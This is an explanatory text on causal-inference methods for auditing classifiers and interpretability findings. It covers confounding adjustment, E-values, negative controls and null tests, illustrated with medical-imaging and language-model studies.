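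**Regression** fits an equation that predicts the outcome from the exposure and the common causes. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* explains that the basic form assumes the exposure has the same effect at every combination of the other variables. Regression also gives an estimate where there is nothing to compare, because it extends the fitted line into regions without data.

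All four methods require three conditions for a causal interpretation. First, there must be no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the variables in C close every backdoor path. The data cannot confirm this, so the auditor has to defend it with the diagram. Second, there must be overlap (the positivity condition from the previous section) at every level of C. If every Mount Sinai X-ray has the token and no NIH X-ray does, no statistical method can separate the token's effect from the hospital's. Third, the exposure must be well defined. "Has this token" probably meets this condition, but "comes from this hospital" does not, because it merges several different interventions.

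### The hip fracture classifier

An auditor can also use adjustment to test whether a classifier relies on suspected confounders, by leaving the classifier unchanged and changing which images it is tested on. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), using 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system, 3% of which showed a fracture.

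The classifier predicted fractures from the image alone with an AUC of 0.78. But models trained on the same images could also identify the scanner model perfectly (an AUC of 1.00) and could often tell whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (0.79). Hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the priority predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the circumstances in which the X-ray was taken.

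Badgeley and colleagues tested whether theirs did by taking the 207 test images with a fracture and selecting about as many without one, using four selection methods. For the matched versions, they repeatedly picked the remaining image with the lowest dissimilarity score over the chosen variables.

| How they selected the images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
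| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on all of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than guessing (its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.58). A classifier that recognised broken bone should still do so when the patients and scanners are similar, so this one was probably predicting fractures from patient and scanner differences. An auditor who matched only on age and sex would have missed this.

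Matching doesn't make the task impossible for every classifier. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 with both random selection and full matching. The comparison is imperfect because the Australian data had fewer variables to match on. The Australian detector also zoomed in on the hip joint at high resolution, whereas Badgeley and colleagues shrank whole X-rays to 299 × 299 pixels and fitted a simple model to ten summary dimensions of a network trained on everyday photographs. Fine fracture lines may have been lost in that process, so I wouldn't generalise from the result for their own model to hip fracture classifiers as a whole.

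The test also can't identify which variable the classifier used. Matching on the patient variables happened to even out the fracture rates of the two most common scanners, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 might reflect the classifier's use of pain and falls, or of the scanner. And since nobody examined individual features, the result can't confirm that any particular feature is a shortcut.

### Toxicity and topic in language models

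Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, applied adjustment to units inside language models. Researchers look for the units that produce toxic text so they can disable them. But some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language than others, so a unit that only responds to politics can be mistaken for one that produces toxic text.

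In their diagram, the prompt q is the exposure, the activation n of a unit is the mediator, and the toxicity y of the response is the outcome. The topic x is a common cause of the prompt and the toxicity. Each "unit" is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of thousands of neurons that occurs once in each layer. The aim is to estimate the indirect effect, which is the part of the prompt's effect that passes through the unit. If μ(q, q′) is the expected toxicity when the model receives prompt q but the unit behaves as it would for prompt q′, then

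indirect effect = μ(q, q′) − μ(q, q).

An experimenter could measure this by running the model on q and pasting in the activation from q′. Fotouhi and colleagues instead estimate it from ordinary runs by reweighting the toxic responses. A response gets more weight if its activation and topic make q′ a more likely prompt than q. They then average the result over many pairs of real prompts.

Inverse probability weights become extreme when the exposure is a long vector, as a prompt is here, so they use **entropy balancing**. This method finds weights w that minimise

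Σ w log w,

subject to the weights being non-negative, summing to 1, and removing the correlation between prompt and topic. Minimising this sum keeps the weights as even as the constraints allow. To limit extreme values further, they accepted approximate balance and clamped the top and bottom 5% of the quantities they averaged.

Two small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, completed prompts from a standard toxicity dataset, and GPT-4 labelled the responses. Without adjustment, some MLPs contributed much more to toxicity than others. Adjusting for topic reduced these differences, especially for Bloomz, so toxicity looked less localised. If the adjusted result is right, disabling a few MLPs would remove less of the toxicity than the unadjusted analysis implies.

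The evidence for this is weak. Only 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's were toxic. "Topic" meant one of three prompt clusters, which is far too coarse to isolate politics. The clusters also had similar toxicity rates (8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz). A common cause with so little relation to the outcome can't confound much, so the flatter curve may partly come from the weighting procedure.

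A more basic difficulty is lack of overlap. A prompt produces the same activations every time the model reads it, so an activation can almost identify its prompt, and there may be no other prompts with that activation to compare. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they compressed the prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each. This makes different prompts look more alike but discards some of the differences between them.

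Compressing the prompt also changes the causal diagram. A language model computes its response from the prompt alone, so the topic can influence the response only through the prompt. With the full prompt as the exposure, there is no backdoor path through the topic. The topic can confound only because the compressed prompt omits some information about it, so the compression may have created some of the bias that the method removes. Ablating the units would test their role directly, but Fotouhi and colleagues left that to future work.

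### Matching to test what a feature means

An auditor can also use matching to test the meaning claim, if they can measure the attributes that might be mistaken for one another. Physics has unusually good data for this. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network that reconstructs the direction of neutrinos from light pulses in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. They trained an SAE with 1,024 features on simulated events and looked for features that respond to "clean" events, in which few of the pulses are "auxiliary", a type prone to noise.

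Clean events also tend to be brighter, so a feature that tracks brightness could be mistaken for one that tracks cleanliness. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore matched events on five variables: the number of pulses, the total charge (a measure of brightness), the number of non-auxiliary pulses, and the two angles of the neutrino's true direction. The best feature separated clean, bright events from dim, auxiliary-dominated ones with an AUC of 0.91 before matching and 0.79 after, and they kept the feature.

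Another feature fell from 0.60 to 0.51, close to guessing, and they rejected it. Clean events were 15 times as common among its strongest 1% of activations as in the data overall, so an analyst naming it from its top examples would almost certainly have called it a cleanliness feature.

If brightness is part of what the feature represents, matching on brightness removes some of the signal the feature is meant to capture. In a separate comparison restricted to clean events, the best feature still distinguished bright events from dim ones with an AUC of 0.82. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore called it a "bright-clean" feature and not simply a measure of quality.

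One feature seemed to respond to events dominated by auxiliary pulses, but attempts to match on the number of non-auxiliary pulses produced no usable pairs. This was a failure of overlap, because that number almost determines whether an event is clean or auxiliary-dominated. The feature passed the remaining checks, but those checks cannot show whether it tracks the type of event or just the pulse count.

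Passing the checks also did not mean that the network used a feature. Removing the bright-clean feature changed the error in the network's direction estimate by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features did. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of that error, and this output did depend on the feature. A model can therefore rely on a feature for one output but not for another.

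### Using features to measure the confounder

Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, use SAE features as the adjustment set rather than testing them as suspected shortcuts. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether reading the news on a phone makes people share more articles. An article's topic may affect both which device people read it on and whether they share it, but the researcher has the article's text and no record of its topic.

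Zhong and colleagues train an SAE with 128 features on embeddings (numerical representations) of the texts. They add features that predict the exposure until none of the rest significantly improves the prediction. They then either match texts on the selected features or use double machine learning, which combines a model of the exposure with a model of the outcome.

To check the estimates against a known effect, they took 18,331 real newsgroup posts and simulated an exposure that raised the outcome by exactly 2. In one version, the exposure and the outcome also depended on whether the post was about computers, religion or something else. The table gives averages over 100 simulations. Coverage is the percentage of simulations in which the confidence interval contained the true effect.

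| Adjustment | Bias | Coverage | Exposed posts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0% | – |
| Matching on a topic model | 0.104 | 28% | 2.1% |
| Matching on all SAE features | 0.021 | 95% | 0.3% |
| Matching on selected SAE features | 0.027 | 77% | 4.8% |
| Double machine learning on embeddings | 0.191 | 0% | – |
| Double machine learning on SAE features | 0.054 | 0% | – |

Matching on all the SAE features appears to work best, but it kept at most 55 exposed posts (last column). Intervals based on so few posts are wide, so they are more likely to contain the true effect. Selecting features kept about 16 times as many exposed posts but lowered the coverage. Double machine learning produced narrow intervals around a biased estimate, so they never contained the true effect. With embeddings, the bias was larger than with no adjustment.

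The simulation also made the effect the same for every post, so discarding 99.7% of the exposed posts did not change the effect being estimated. In real data the effect would probably vary, and the estimate would apply only to the few exposed posts that had a match.

The results were less clear for 62,007 European Union legal texts, which can each have several topics. Matching on all the SAE features and matching on the topic model gave almost the same bias (0.034). SAE matching had better coverage (92% against 59%), but it kept only 0.25% of the exposed texts, compared with 21% for the topic model.

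An auditor could use in the same way features that reveal an unrecorded hospital, which are the surrogate confounders of the previous section. But Zhong and colleagues point out that the text (here, the image) must also exist before the exposure, which rules out the token as the exposure, and that the features must contain all the confounding information.

### When adjustment makes things worse

Unmeasured confounding is always possible, but adjusting for every available variable can add bias. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* (Baumeister, Leiva-Escobar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a study of whether thiazides, a type of blood pressure drug, cause tooth decay. The analyst should adjust for obesity because it affects both the choice of drug and the risk of decay. The analyst should not adjust for dry mouth, a mediator through which thiazides may cause decay,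 or for diabetes, which is a collider if both thiazides and a sugary diet raise the risk of it.

An auditor can make the same mistakes with a network. One is to adjust for the activations of a later layer when measuring how much a feature affects the output. Those activations are mediators, so a feature that the model relies on heavily could appear to do nothing. Another is to compare only images with the same classifier score when testing whether the token and pneumonia are associated. If the classifier responds to both, this comparison has the same bias as naming a feature from its top images.

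If the full diagram is uncertain, Baumeister and colleagues suggest the disjunctive cause criterion, under which the analyst adjusts for every measured variable that precedes the exposure and causes the exposure, the outcome or both. The exception is an instrumental variable, which affects the exposure and is connected to the outcome only through it. In the earlier example of M-bias, this rule would correctly exclude the urgent tag, because the tag causes neither the token nor pneumonia.

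Even a correct adjustment can mislead someone who reads too much from it. Medical papers often use one regression to estimate the effect of an exposure and then print the coefficients of all the variables side by side, usually in the paper's second table. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against interpreting them all as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with smoking and age as confounders:

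log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age.

In the diagram, age affects smoking, and both affect HIV and stroke. β₁ is then the total effect of HIV. But β₂ leaves out any effect that smoking has through HIV, and β₃ leaves out any effect of age through smoking or HIV.

The problem gets worse if an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke. β₁ is still correct, because adjusting for smoking closes the path from HIV through that factor. But β₂ is now confounded, and β₃ is too, because smoking is a common effect of age and the unmeasured factor, and adjusting for smoking connects the two.

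The same error is easy to make in an audit. In the North and South example, suppose that for patients with the same condition, the token adds 10 points to a classifier's score and everything else about a North image adds 5. Among those patients, a regression of the score on token and hospital gives coefficients of 10 and 5. North puts the token on 80% of its images and South on 10%, so coming from North raises the score by an average of 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 12 points. The hospital's coefficient leaves out the 7 points that come through the token, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the coefficients that the token matters twice as much as the hospital.

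The usual remedy is a separate regression for each effect of interest, with its own adjustment set. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* also advises against reporting the other coefficients. An analyst who ranks 50 features by their coefficients in one regression would need a diagram in which the same adjustment set worked for all 50, and I doubt many could draw one.

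### The E-value

After adjusting for everything on the list, the auditor still has to worry about what isn't on it. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose a number for this, the **E-value**. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome, beyond the variables already adjusted for, to explain away an association completely. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

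E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If pneumonia is twice as common among images with some attribute as among images without it, the risk ratio (RR) is 2.0 and the E-value is 2 + √2 = 3.41. For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst uses 1/RR instead.

The formula comes from a limit on how much bias a confounder can cause. Let RR_EU be how many times as common the confounder is among the exposed, and RR_UD how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. The confounder can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most

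B = (RR_UD × RR_EU) / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1).

Setting both ratios to the same value and solving for B = RR gives the E-value.

VanderWeele and Ding apply this to a study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants who were exclusively breastfed. The study did not adjust for smoking. If smoking made such deaths four times as likely and were twice as common among mothers who used formula, B would be 1.6, and the true ratio would still be at least 3.9/1.6 = 2.4. The E-value is 7.26 for the estimate of 3.9 and 3.0 for the lower end of its confidence interval, 1.8.

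A confounder as strong as the E-value could explain away the association, but it might not, because a rare confounder causes less bias. The E-value also covers only confounding, not selection bias or measurement error. A low E-value means the evidence for a causal effect is weak. It isn't evidence that there is no effect, so an auditor can't cite it to show that a flagged attribute is spurious.

High E-values may give false reassurance. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) reviewed papers that reported E-values and found that few concluded that confounding threatened their results. Yet their E-values were similar in size to those in papers that acknowledged the problem. A reply, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020), agreed that researchers can misuse E-values but noted that 52 of the 69 comparison papers had not discussed unmeasured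 confounding at all.

Whether an E-value is high depends on how strong the confounders in a field tend to be, and in hospital images they can be very strong. Pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and NIH, for example, differed by a factor of 28. In the North and South data, the hospital explains the whole association between the token and pneumonia, even though the unadjusted risk ratio of 3.8 gives an E-value of about 7, similar to that of the breastfeeding result. Pneumonia is 15 times as common at North as at South, and North supplies 89% of the images with the token but only 18% of those without it, a ratio of 4.9. Together, these ratios allow a bias factor of up to 3.9, which is enough to explain the risk ratio of 3.8. The ratio of 4.9 is well below the E-value, but the ratio of 15 is far enough above it to compensate.

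## Run negative controls for shared bias

An E-value describes how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away an association, but not whether such a confounder exists. To look for evidence of one, researchers can repeat their analysis on a relationship that they know isn't causal but that is open to the same bias. If they still find an association that chance can't explain, some bias must have produced it.

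The classic example is flu vaccination. Many observational studies found that vaccinated older people were much less likely to die during the flu season than unvaccinated ones. A flu vaccine can hardly prevent deaths when almost no flu is circulating, so the two groups should die at about the same rate outside the season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested this with eight years of data on 72,527 people aged 65 and over. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people, with 95% confidence intervals.

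| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital admission for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the flu season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the flu season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die before flu season started, probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Adjusting for the diagnoses in their medical records didn't correct for this and moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods. An analyst who had only the flu-season figures might have taken that shift as a sign that the protective effect was real.

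The comparison shows that there is bias, but not how much of the 0.56 is due to it. Dividing 0.56 by the pre-season figure gives 1.44, which would mean the vaccine raised deaths by 44%, while dividing it by the post-season figure gives 0.76, a 24% reduction. The bias apparently weakened over the year, and nobody knows how large it was during the season.

### The two conditions

In this study, death before the season is a **negative control outcome**, which replaces the real outcome in the analysis. A **negative control exposure** replaces the real exposure instead. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) with popularising the term in epidemiology and with the two conditions that a control must meet:

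1. There is no causal link. The exposure doesn't affect the control outcome, or the control exposure doesn't affect the outcome.
2. The control shares its bias structure with the variable it replaces. If the worry is confounding, the same common causes must be at work.

Another control outcome for the flu vaccine is hospital admission for an injury (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022, *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*). Li, Shi and colleagues suggest the previous year's flu vaccine or a tetanus vaccine as a control exposure (2023, *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness*). Neither protects against this year's strain, but people who readily seek medical care are more likely to get these vaccines and this year's flu vaccine. People who got last year's flu vaccine are also more likely to get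 this year's, so the analyst has to compare people with the same current vaccination status.

The second condition, that the control shares the bias, is easy to neglect. Being born on an odd-numbered day doesn't prevent flu either, so it meets the first condition. But healthy people are no more likely than others to be born on such days, so finding no association between birth date and deaths would not help judge the vaccine studies. Data cannot confirm that a control shares the right bias, so the analyst has to argue for it from the causal diagram. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls. Of these, 43.5% did not specify the type of bias being tested for, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

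### Steps for a model audit

Bots and colleagues wrote their guidance for studies of patients, but an auditor could adapt its steps to a model. Suppose a metal token appears in 80% of X-rays from a made-up hospital, North, and 10% of those from another, South. A probe can predict the token from a pneumonia classifier's activations, so an analyst concludes that the classifier represents the token. The probe might instead be picking up other differences between the hospitals.

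1. List the suspected biases and their expected direction. Here, the hospital affects both the token and the rest of the image, so the probe's score for the token is probably too high.
2. Choose candidates with no causal link. The auditor could invent an attribute that exists only as a column in the spreadsheet. Nothing in the images changes, so the classifier cannot represent it.
3. Check that the candidate shares the bias. The auditor assigns the invented attribute at random to 80% of the images from North and 10% of those from South, so it is as strongly linked to the hospital as the token is.
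4. Decide in advance what counts as a null result. A score that doesn't differ significantly from chance is a poor criterion, because a small sample can produce one too. A better rule might be that the upper end of the control's confidence interval, measured from chance level, must be less than a fifth of the token's score.
5. Run the same analysis again, changing only the attribute. The probe, the layer and the images stay the same.
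6. Interpret the result. If the invented attribute scores as high as the token, differences between the hospitals are enough to explain the probe's success. If the token scores much higher, the activations contain something more specific, although it could still be a cue that goes with the token within each hospital, such as the X-ray room.

Bots and colleagues recommend deciding before the analysis whether the control must share every confounder or only the main ones, and whether its bias must match in size or only in direction. If the control is rare, the analysis may also have too little data to detect anything, which is another reason to give the invented attribute the same frequency as the token.

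Different biases need different controls. The following ones are also constructed examples.

| Bias | How it could produce a false flag | Control that would share it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | The hospital affects both the token and the rest of the image | An invented attribute, as common as the token at each hospital |
| Selection | The audit set includes only images with a token, pneumonia or both | An invented attribute, with the same inclusion rule applied to it in place of the token |
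| Measurement error | The people recording the tokens know the diagnosis and look harder at images with pneumonia | A small mark pasted into random images, which the same people have to record |

### Predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays

An auditor can also keep the images and training procedure but replace the label with one the images should not reveal. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) in effect did this with knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study. They trained networks to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

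Hill and colleagues attribute these results to cues such as site markers and differences in X-ray equipment. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a separate study of knee X-rays, describes a network that identified the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy. If drinking habits differ between centres, the networks could use the centre to predict them, just as the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues used the hospital. Attempts to remove such cues were only marginally successful, because the networks then used patterns they had previously ignored. The networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

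An AUC of 0.73 for predicting a knee disease from the same X-rays is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything about the disease. An AUC of 0.95 would be more impressive, but site cues will predict the disease better than they predict beer drinking if the disease differs more between centres.

Beer drinking also meets the first condition only approximately. A knee X-ray contains information about age, sex and body size, all of which are related to drinking, so part of the 0.73 may come from anatomy rather than the centre. To isolate the centre's contribution, an auditor could match drinkers and abstainers on these variables before training the network.

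The networks' predictions also came with saliency maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes as spurious. An auditor with a saliency map for a real diagnosis could also make one for beer drinking. If the two maps highlight the same areas, the diagnosis map is poor evidence that the network found signs of disease there.

### ICON and an artifact the classifier never saw

Rane and colleagues used a negative control exposure to test methods meant to measure which concepts a network relies on. They trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions, after removing any that showed a microscope lens. They then pasted a lens artifact into 10% to 90% of the melanoma images in the audit data, which raised the correlation between artifact and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. They used the same classifier each time, and it had been trained without the artifact, so its measured reliance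 on the artifact should have stayed near zero.

With a linear probe, the artifact's score rose with the correlation and reached 12% of the total across all 18 variables (nine artifacts and nine diagnoses), about twice an even share. Scores from two versions of concept activation vectors stayed high and fluctuated. With Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, the artifact's importance in the last two layers was below 1% for all nine audit datasets.

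The probe can predict the artifact from the signs of melanoma alone. Drenkow and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate network for each value of the label. Fitting the probe only to melanoma images should avoid it here too, because Rane and colleagues placed the artifact at random among those images.

That fix is not enough when several attributes are correlated. In another test, Rane and colleagues took a classifier trained to use the lens artifact and pasted a timestamp, which the classifier had never seen, into images that had the lens. ICON again gave the timestamp an importance below 1%, while one version of concept vectors gave it about 9% and the other gave it anywhere from 0.5% to 11%. An auditor using a probe would have to hold both the diagnosis and the lens constant to avoid this error. Holding 30 correlated attributes constant would soon leave no images to compare.

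ICON instead divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the recorded concepts at once, in two steps. The auditor puts the activations in a matrix H, with one row per image, and the concepts and the outcome in a matrix C. A technique called partial least squares finds weight vectors u and v, each of length 1, that maximise

Cov(Hu, Cv).

Hu is then a direction in the layer, and Cv is the combination of concepts that varies most strongly with it. The method subtracts this pair from both matrices, finds the next pair in what remains, and stops when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared cross-covariance.

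The second step shares out the variance that each pair explains. It ranks the concepts by their squared weights in v, adds them one at a time to a regression that predicts Hu, and credits each concept only with the variance it explains beyond those already in the regression. Summing over all the pairs gives the importance of each concept, and

(sum of all importances) + (unexplained share) = 1.

Any variance that two concepts share is therefore credited to the one with the larger weight. Suppose a layer tracks only a person's sex, and sex has a correlation of 0.23 with binge drinking. On its own, binge drinking would explain 0.23², or about 5%, of the layer's variance. But sex enters the regression first and explains all of the layer's variance, so adding binge drinking explains nothing more.

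Rane and colleagues adopted this rule as a convention to reduce false positives, but it can hide a shortcut that overlaps with something the network uses more. In the training X-rays of Fel and colleagues, where chest drains and pneumothorax always occurred together, the two columns would be identical, so ICON could not separate their contributions. ICON also misses concepts that the layer encodes nonlinearly and can't identify concepts that nobody recorded. The contributions of both go into the unexplained share.

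Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images of coloured shapes, where they controlled every cause and could compare its results with the truth. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no influence on the image, so their true importance was zero. When such a concept had a correlation of 0.6 with one that did influence the image, the probe gave it 8 to 12 times as much importance as when it had no correlation. With ICON, the factor was 1.0 to 1.2. ICON still assigned 34% and 22% of the total importance to the wrong variables in two internal layers, compared with 52% and 39% for the best alternatives.

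A method that always returned zero would pass every negative control, so Rane and colleagues also needed positive controls, where they knew the shortcut was real. They trained classifiers with the lens artifact in 10% to 90% of the melanoma images. The artifact's importance at the output rose to 43%, and its contribution to accuracy rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points.

In the skin-lesion test, Rane and colleagues assumed that artifacts absent from the training images had zero true importance. But a classifier trained on images without lenses may still react to one, for instance because the lens's edge resembles the border of a lesion. An auditor could check by running the classifier on the same images with and without the artifact.

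### What ICON found in brain scans

Rane and colleagues then applied ICON to a problem with no known answer. They trained a network to distinguish people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do, using about 6,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study. Its accuracy was 60.0%, against 50% for guessing. A probe assigned importance to sex, drinking and several health variables, so it was unclear whether the network had found signs of drinking in the brain. With ICON, sex explained more of the output's variance than any other concept, and drinking explained almost nothing beyond what sex explained.

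To check this, they trained a second network on a sample of similar size in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so the advantage over guessing shrank by about two thirds. This is good evidence that the correlation with sex made the task easier, but it is indirect evidence about the first network, which they didn't test on the balanced sample. The second network may have found a faint signal of drinking, since its accuracy was roughly 2.3 standard errors above chance with about 1,200 people in the test set.

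Another network predicted people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. According to the probe, the most important concepts after age were employment status and sex, but ICON gave both almost no importance. It attributed about 77% of the variance in the predictions to age and left about 22% unexplained.

Rane and colleagues checked the disputed concepts in two ways. They first compared the network's error on ordinary test sets with its error on sets where a concept was no longer correlated with age. The average error changed by less than 0.07 years for sex and the five other concepts they could test. They could not test employment status this way because the youngest groups included no retired people, which violates positivity. They then tested whether predictions still varied with each concept among people of the same age, holding the other disputed concepts constant.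 They found no significant dependence on employment status or sex. The three concepts that passed this test were those ICON had ranked highest after age, with scan date first.

### Calibration with many controls

A single negative control can reveal a bias, and a large set of them can give an idea of how big the bias usually is. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, proposed using such a set to correct p-values. They tried this on two drug-safety questions, with 37 and 67 control drugs that do not cause the side effect in question. Every control has a true effect of zero, so if its estimate is further from zero than chance would allow, the difference is bias. They fit a normal distribution to these biases:

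yᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ² + sᵢ²),

where yᵢ is the estimated log risk ratio for control i, sᵢ is its standard error, μ is the average bias and τ is the standard deviation of the bias. For the real drug, with estimate y and standard error s, the usual test statistic is y/s. The calibrated version is

z = (y − μ) / √(τ² + s²).

Suppose the real drug has a risk ratio of 1.5, which is a log ratio of 0.405, with a standard error of 0.10. The usual statistic is 4.05, for a p-value of about 0.00005. If the controls have an average bias of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15, then

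z = (0.405 − 0.10) / √(0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.305 / 0.180 = 1.69,

and the p-value rises to 0.09. Subtracting the average bias only lowers the statistic to 3.05. Most of the change comes from not knowing how strongly the bias affects this particular drug. More patients wouldn't help much either. Even with a standard error of zero, z would be only 0.305/0.15 = 2.03.

Schuemie and colleagues found that most observational studies would report a significant effect where none exists, and that calibration reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5%. After calibration, at least 54% of published findings with p < 0.05 were no longer significant. But calibrated and uncalibrated p-values were similar in *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis*, because between 91% and 96% of the controls' confidence intervals included the true value, close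 to the expected 95%.

Schuemie and colleagues require the set of controls as a whole to cover the relevant biases, but each control need not share the bias of the real comparison. Otherwise, the calibrated p-values are no more reliable than the ordinary ones. Hwang and colleagues found that calibration works best when unmeasured confounding is the main problem and the controls share its structure. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, is developing a version for sets with some invalid controls. Calibration also makes it easier to miss real effects, because it widens the range of results that count as compatible with no effect.

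An auditor could calibrate a flag in the same way, by scoring 40 attributes that the classifier cannot rely on. Many interpretability scores can't fall below zero, so a normal distribution may fit them badly, but the auditor could simply rank the token's score among the controls' scores. If 2 of the 40 controls score at least as high as the token, the p-value is about (2 + 1)/(40 + 1), or 7%. The auditor shouldn't create all 40 controls the same way. Forty invented spreadsheet columns that correlate with the hospital would share one bias and wouldn't reveal others, such as errors in how people recorded the token.

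### How a control can mislead

A negative control can show no association because two biases cancel out. If confounding makes a control outcome 25% more common among the exposed, and selection makes it 20% less common, the risk ratio is 1.25 × 0.80 = 1.00. The real outcome may have the same confounding without the selection, so its estimate would still be biased. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that no finite sample can prove that a control has no association, and that a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main analysis. For example, frailty might affect injuries slightly but deaths greatly.

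A control that shows an association may reflect a bias unrelated to the suspected one. Suppose an auditor adjusts for the hospital, and a control mark still appears associated with pneumonia. The auditor might then adjust for more hospital variables, when the real problem is that the people recording the marks knew the diagnoses. To separate the two explanations, the auditor could paste the mark into images at random and have people record it without seeing the diagnosis.

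Negative controls are also poor at detecting errors that weaken associations. If labellers often overlook the token, its link with pneumonia will look weaker than it is, but an invented attribute with no link will still correctly show none. Bots and colleagues suggest using positive controls for these errors, such as an artifact that the auditor has trained a copy of the classifier to use. They also warn against averaging negative controls that disagree, since opposite biases could cancel out, and mention the option of ranking the controls by credibility before seeing the results.

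### Double negative controls

With one control exposure and one control outcome, it is sometimes possible to remove a bias as well as detect it. Let A be flu vaccination, Y admission to hospital with flu, and U a person's unrecorded tendency to look after their health. The control exposure Z is last year's flu vaccine, and the control outcome W is admission for an injury. In the simplest version, all effects are linear:

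E[Y | A, U] = θA + bU and E[W | A, U] = cU,

leaving out constants. The aim is to find θ, the effect of the vaccine. Since Z affects neither Y nor W directly, averaging over U among people with the same A and Z gives

E[Y | A, Z] = θA + (b/c) × E[W | A, Z].

U has disappeared, and we can observe every remaining quantity except θ and b/c. Suppose that among people with the same current vaccination status, those who were vaccinated last year have 3 fewer flu admissions per 1,000 and 1.5 fewer injuries. Only U can explain these differences, so b/c = 2. Now suppose that among people with the same status last year, those vaccinated this year have 10 fewer flu admissions and 2 fewer injuries. Confounding accounts for 2 × 2 = 4 of the 10, and the vaccine prevents the other 6.

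The method requires much stronger assumptions than detecting a bias does. Both controls must respond to every part of U. If U combines caution and wealth, a single pair of controls that reflects only caution will not remove the confounding by wealth. Some function of the control outcome (here, b/c times W) must also reproduce the confounding of the real outcome at every level of U. Li and colleagues extended the approach to studies that include only people who sought a test, but they also had to assume that vaccination affects who gets tested only by preventing infection. Bots and colleagues point to a simulation in which corrections based on negative control exposures were unreliable when the exposure or the control was measured with error.

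The two controls must not affect each other either. Tetanus vaccination and injury are each reasonable controls for a flu vaccine study, but doctors often give a tetanus vaccine because of an injury, so the two can't be used as a pair.

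## Rule out artifacts of the interpretability method

Negative controls test for bias in the data. A flag can also be an artifact of the analysis, meaning that the probe, saliency method or dictionary produced it and the model does not rely on anything that matches it. An auditor can check for this with a null test, which runs the same procedure where there is nothing to find to see whether the flag still appears. Each kind of artifact needs a different null test.

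| How the flag arises | Null test |
|---|---|
| A saliency map traces outlines in the image | Compute the map again after randomising the network's weights |
| A probe learns the attribute itself | Train the same probe on random labels |
| The feature's name comes from too few examples | Name the features of a random network in the same way |
| An analyst searches thousands of features | Compare each feature with an artificial decoy |
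| The dictionary splits or merges concepts | Train it again with another random seed and another size |

### Saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two null tests for saliency methods. The first replaces a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the saliency map at each step. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

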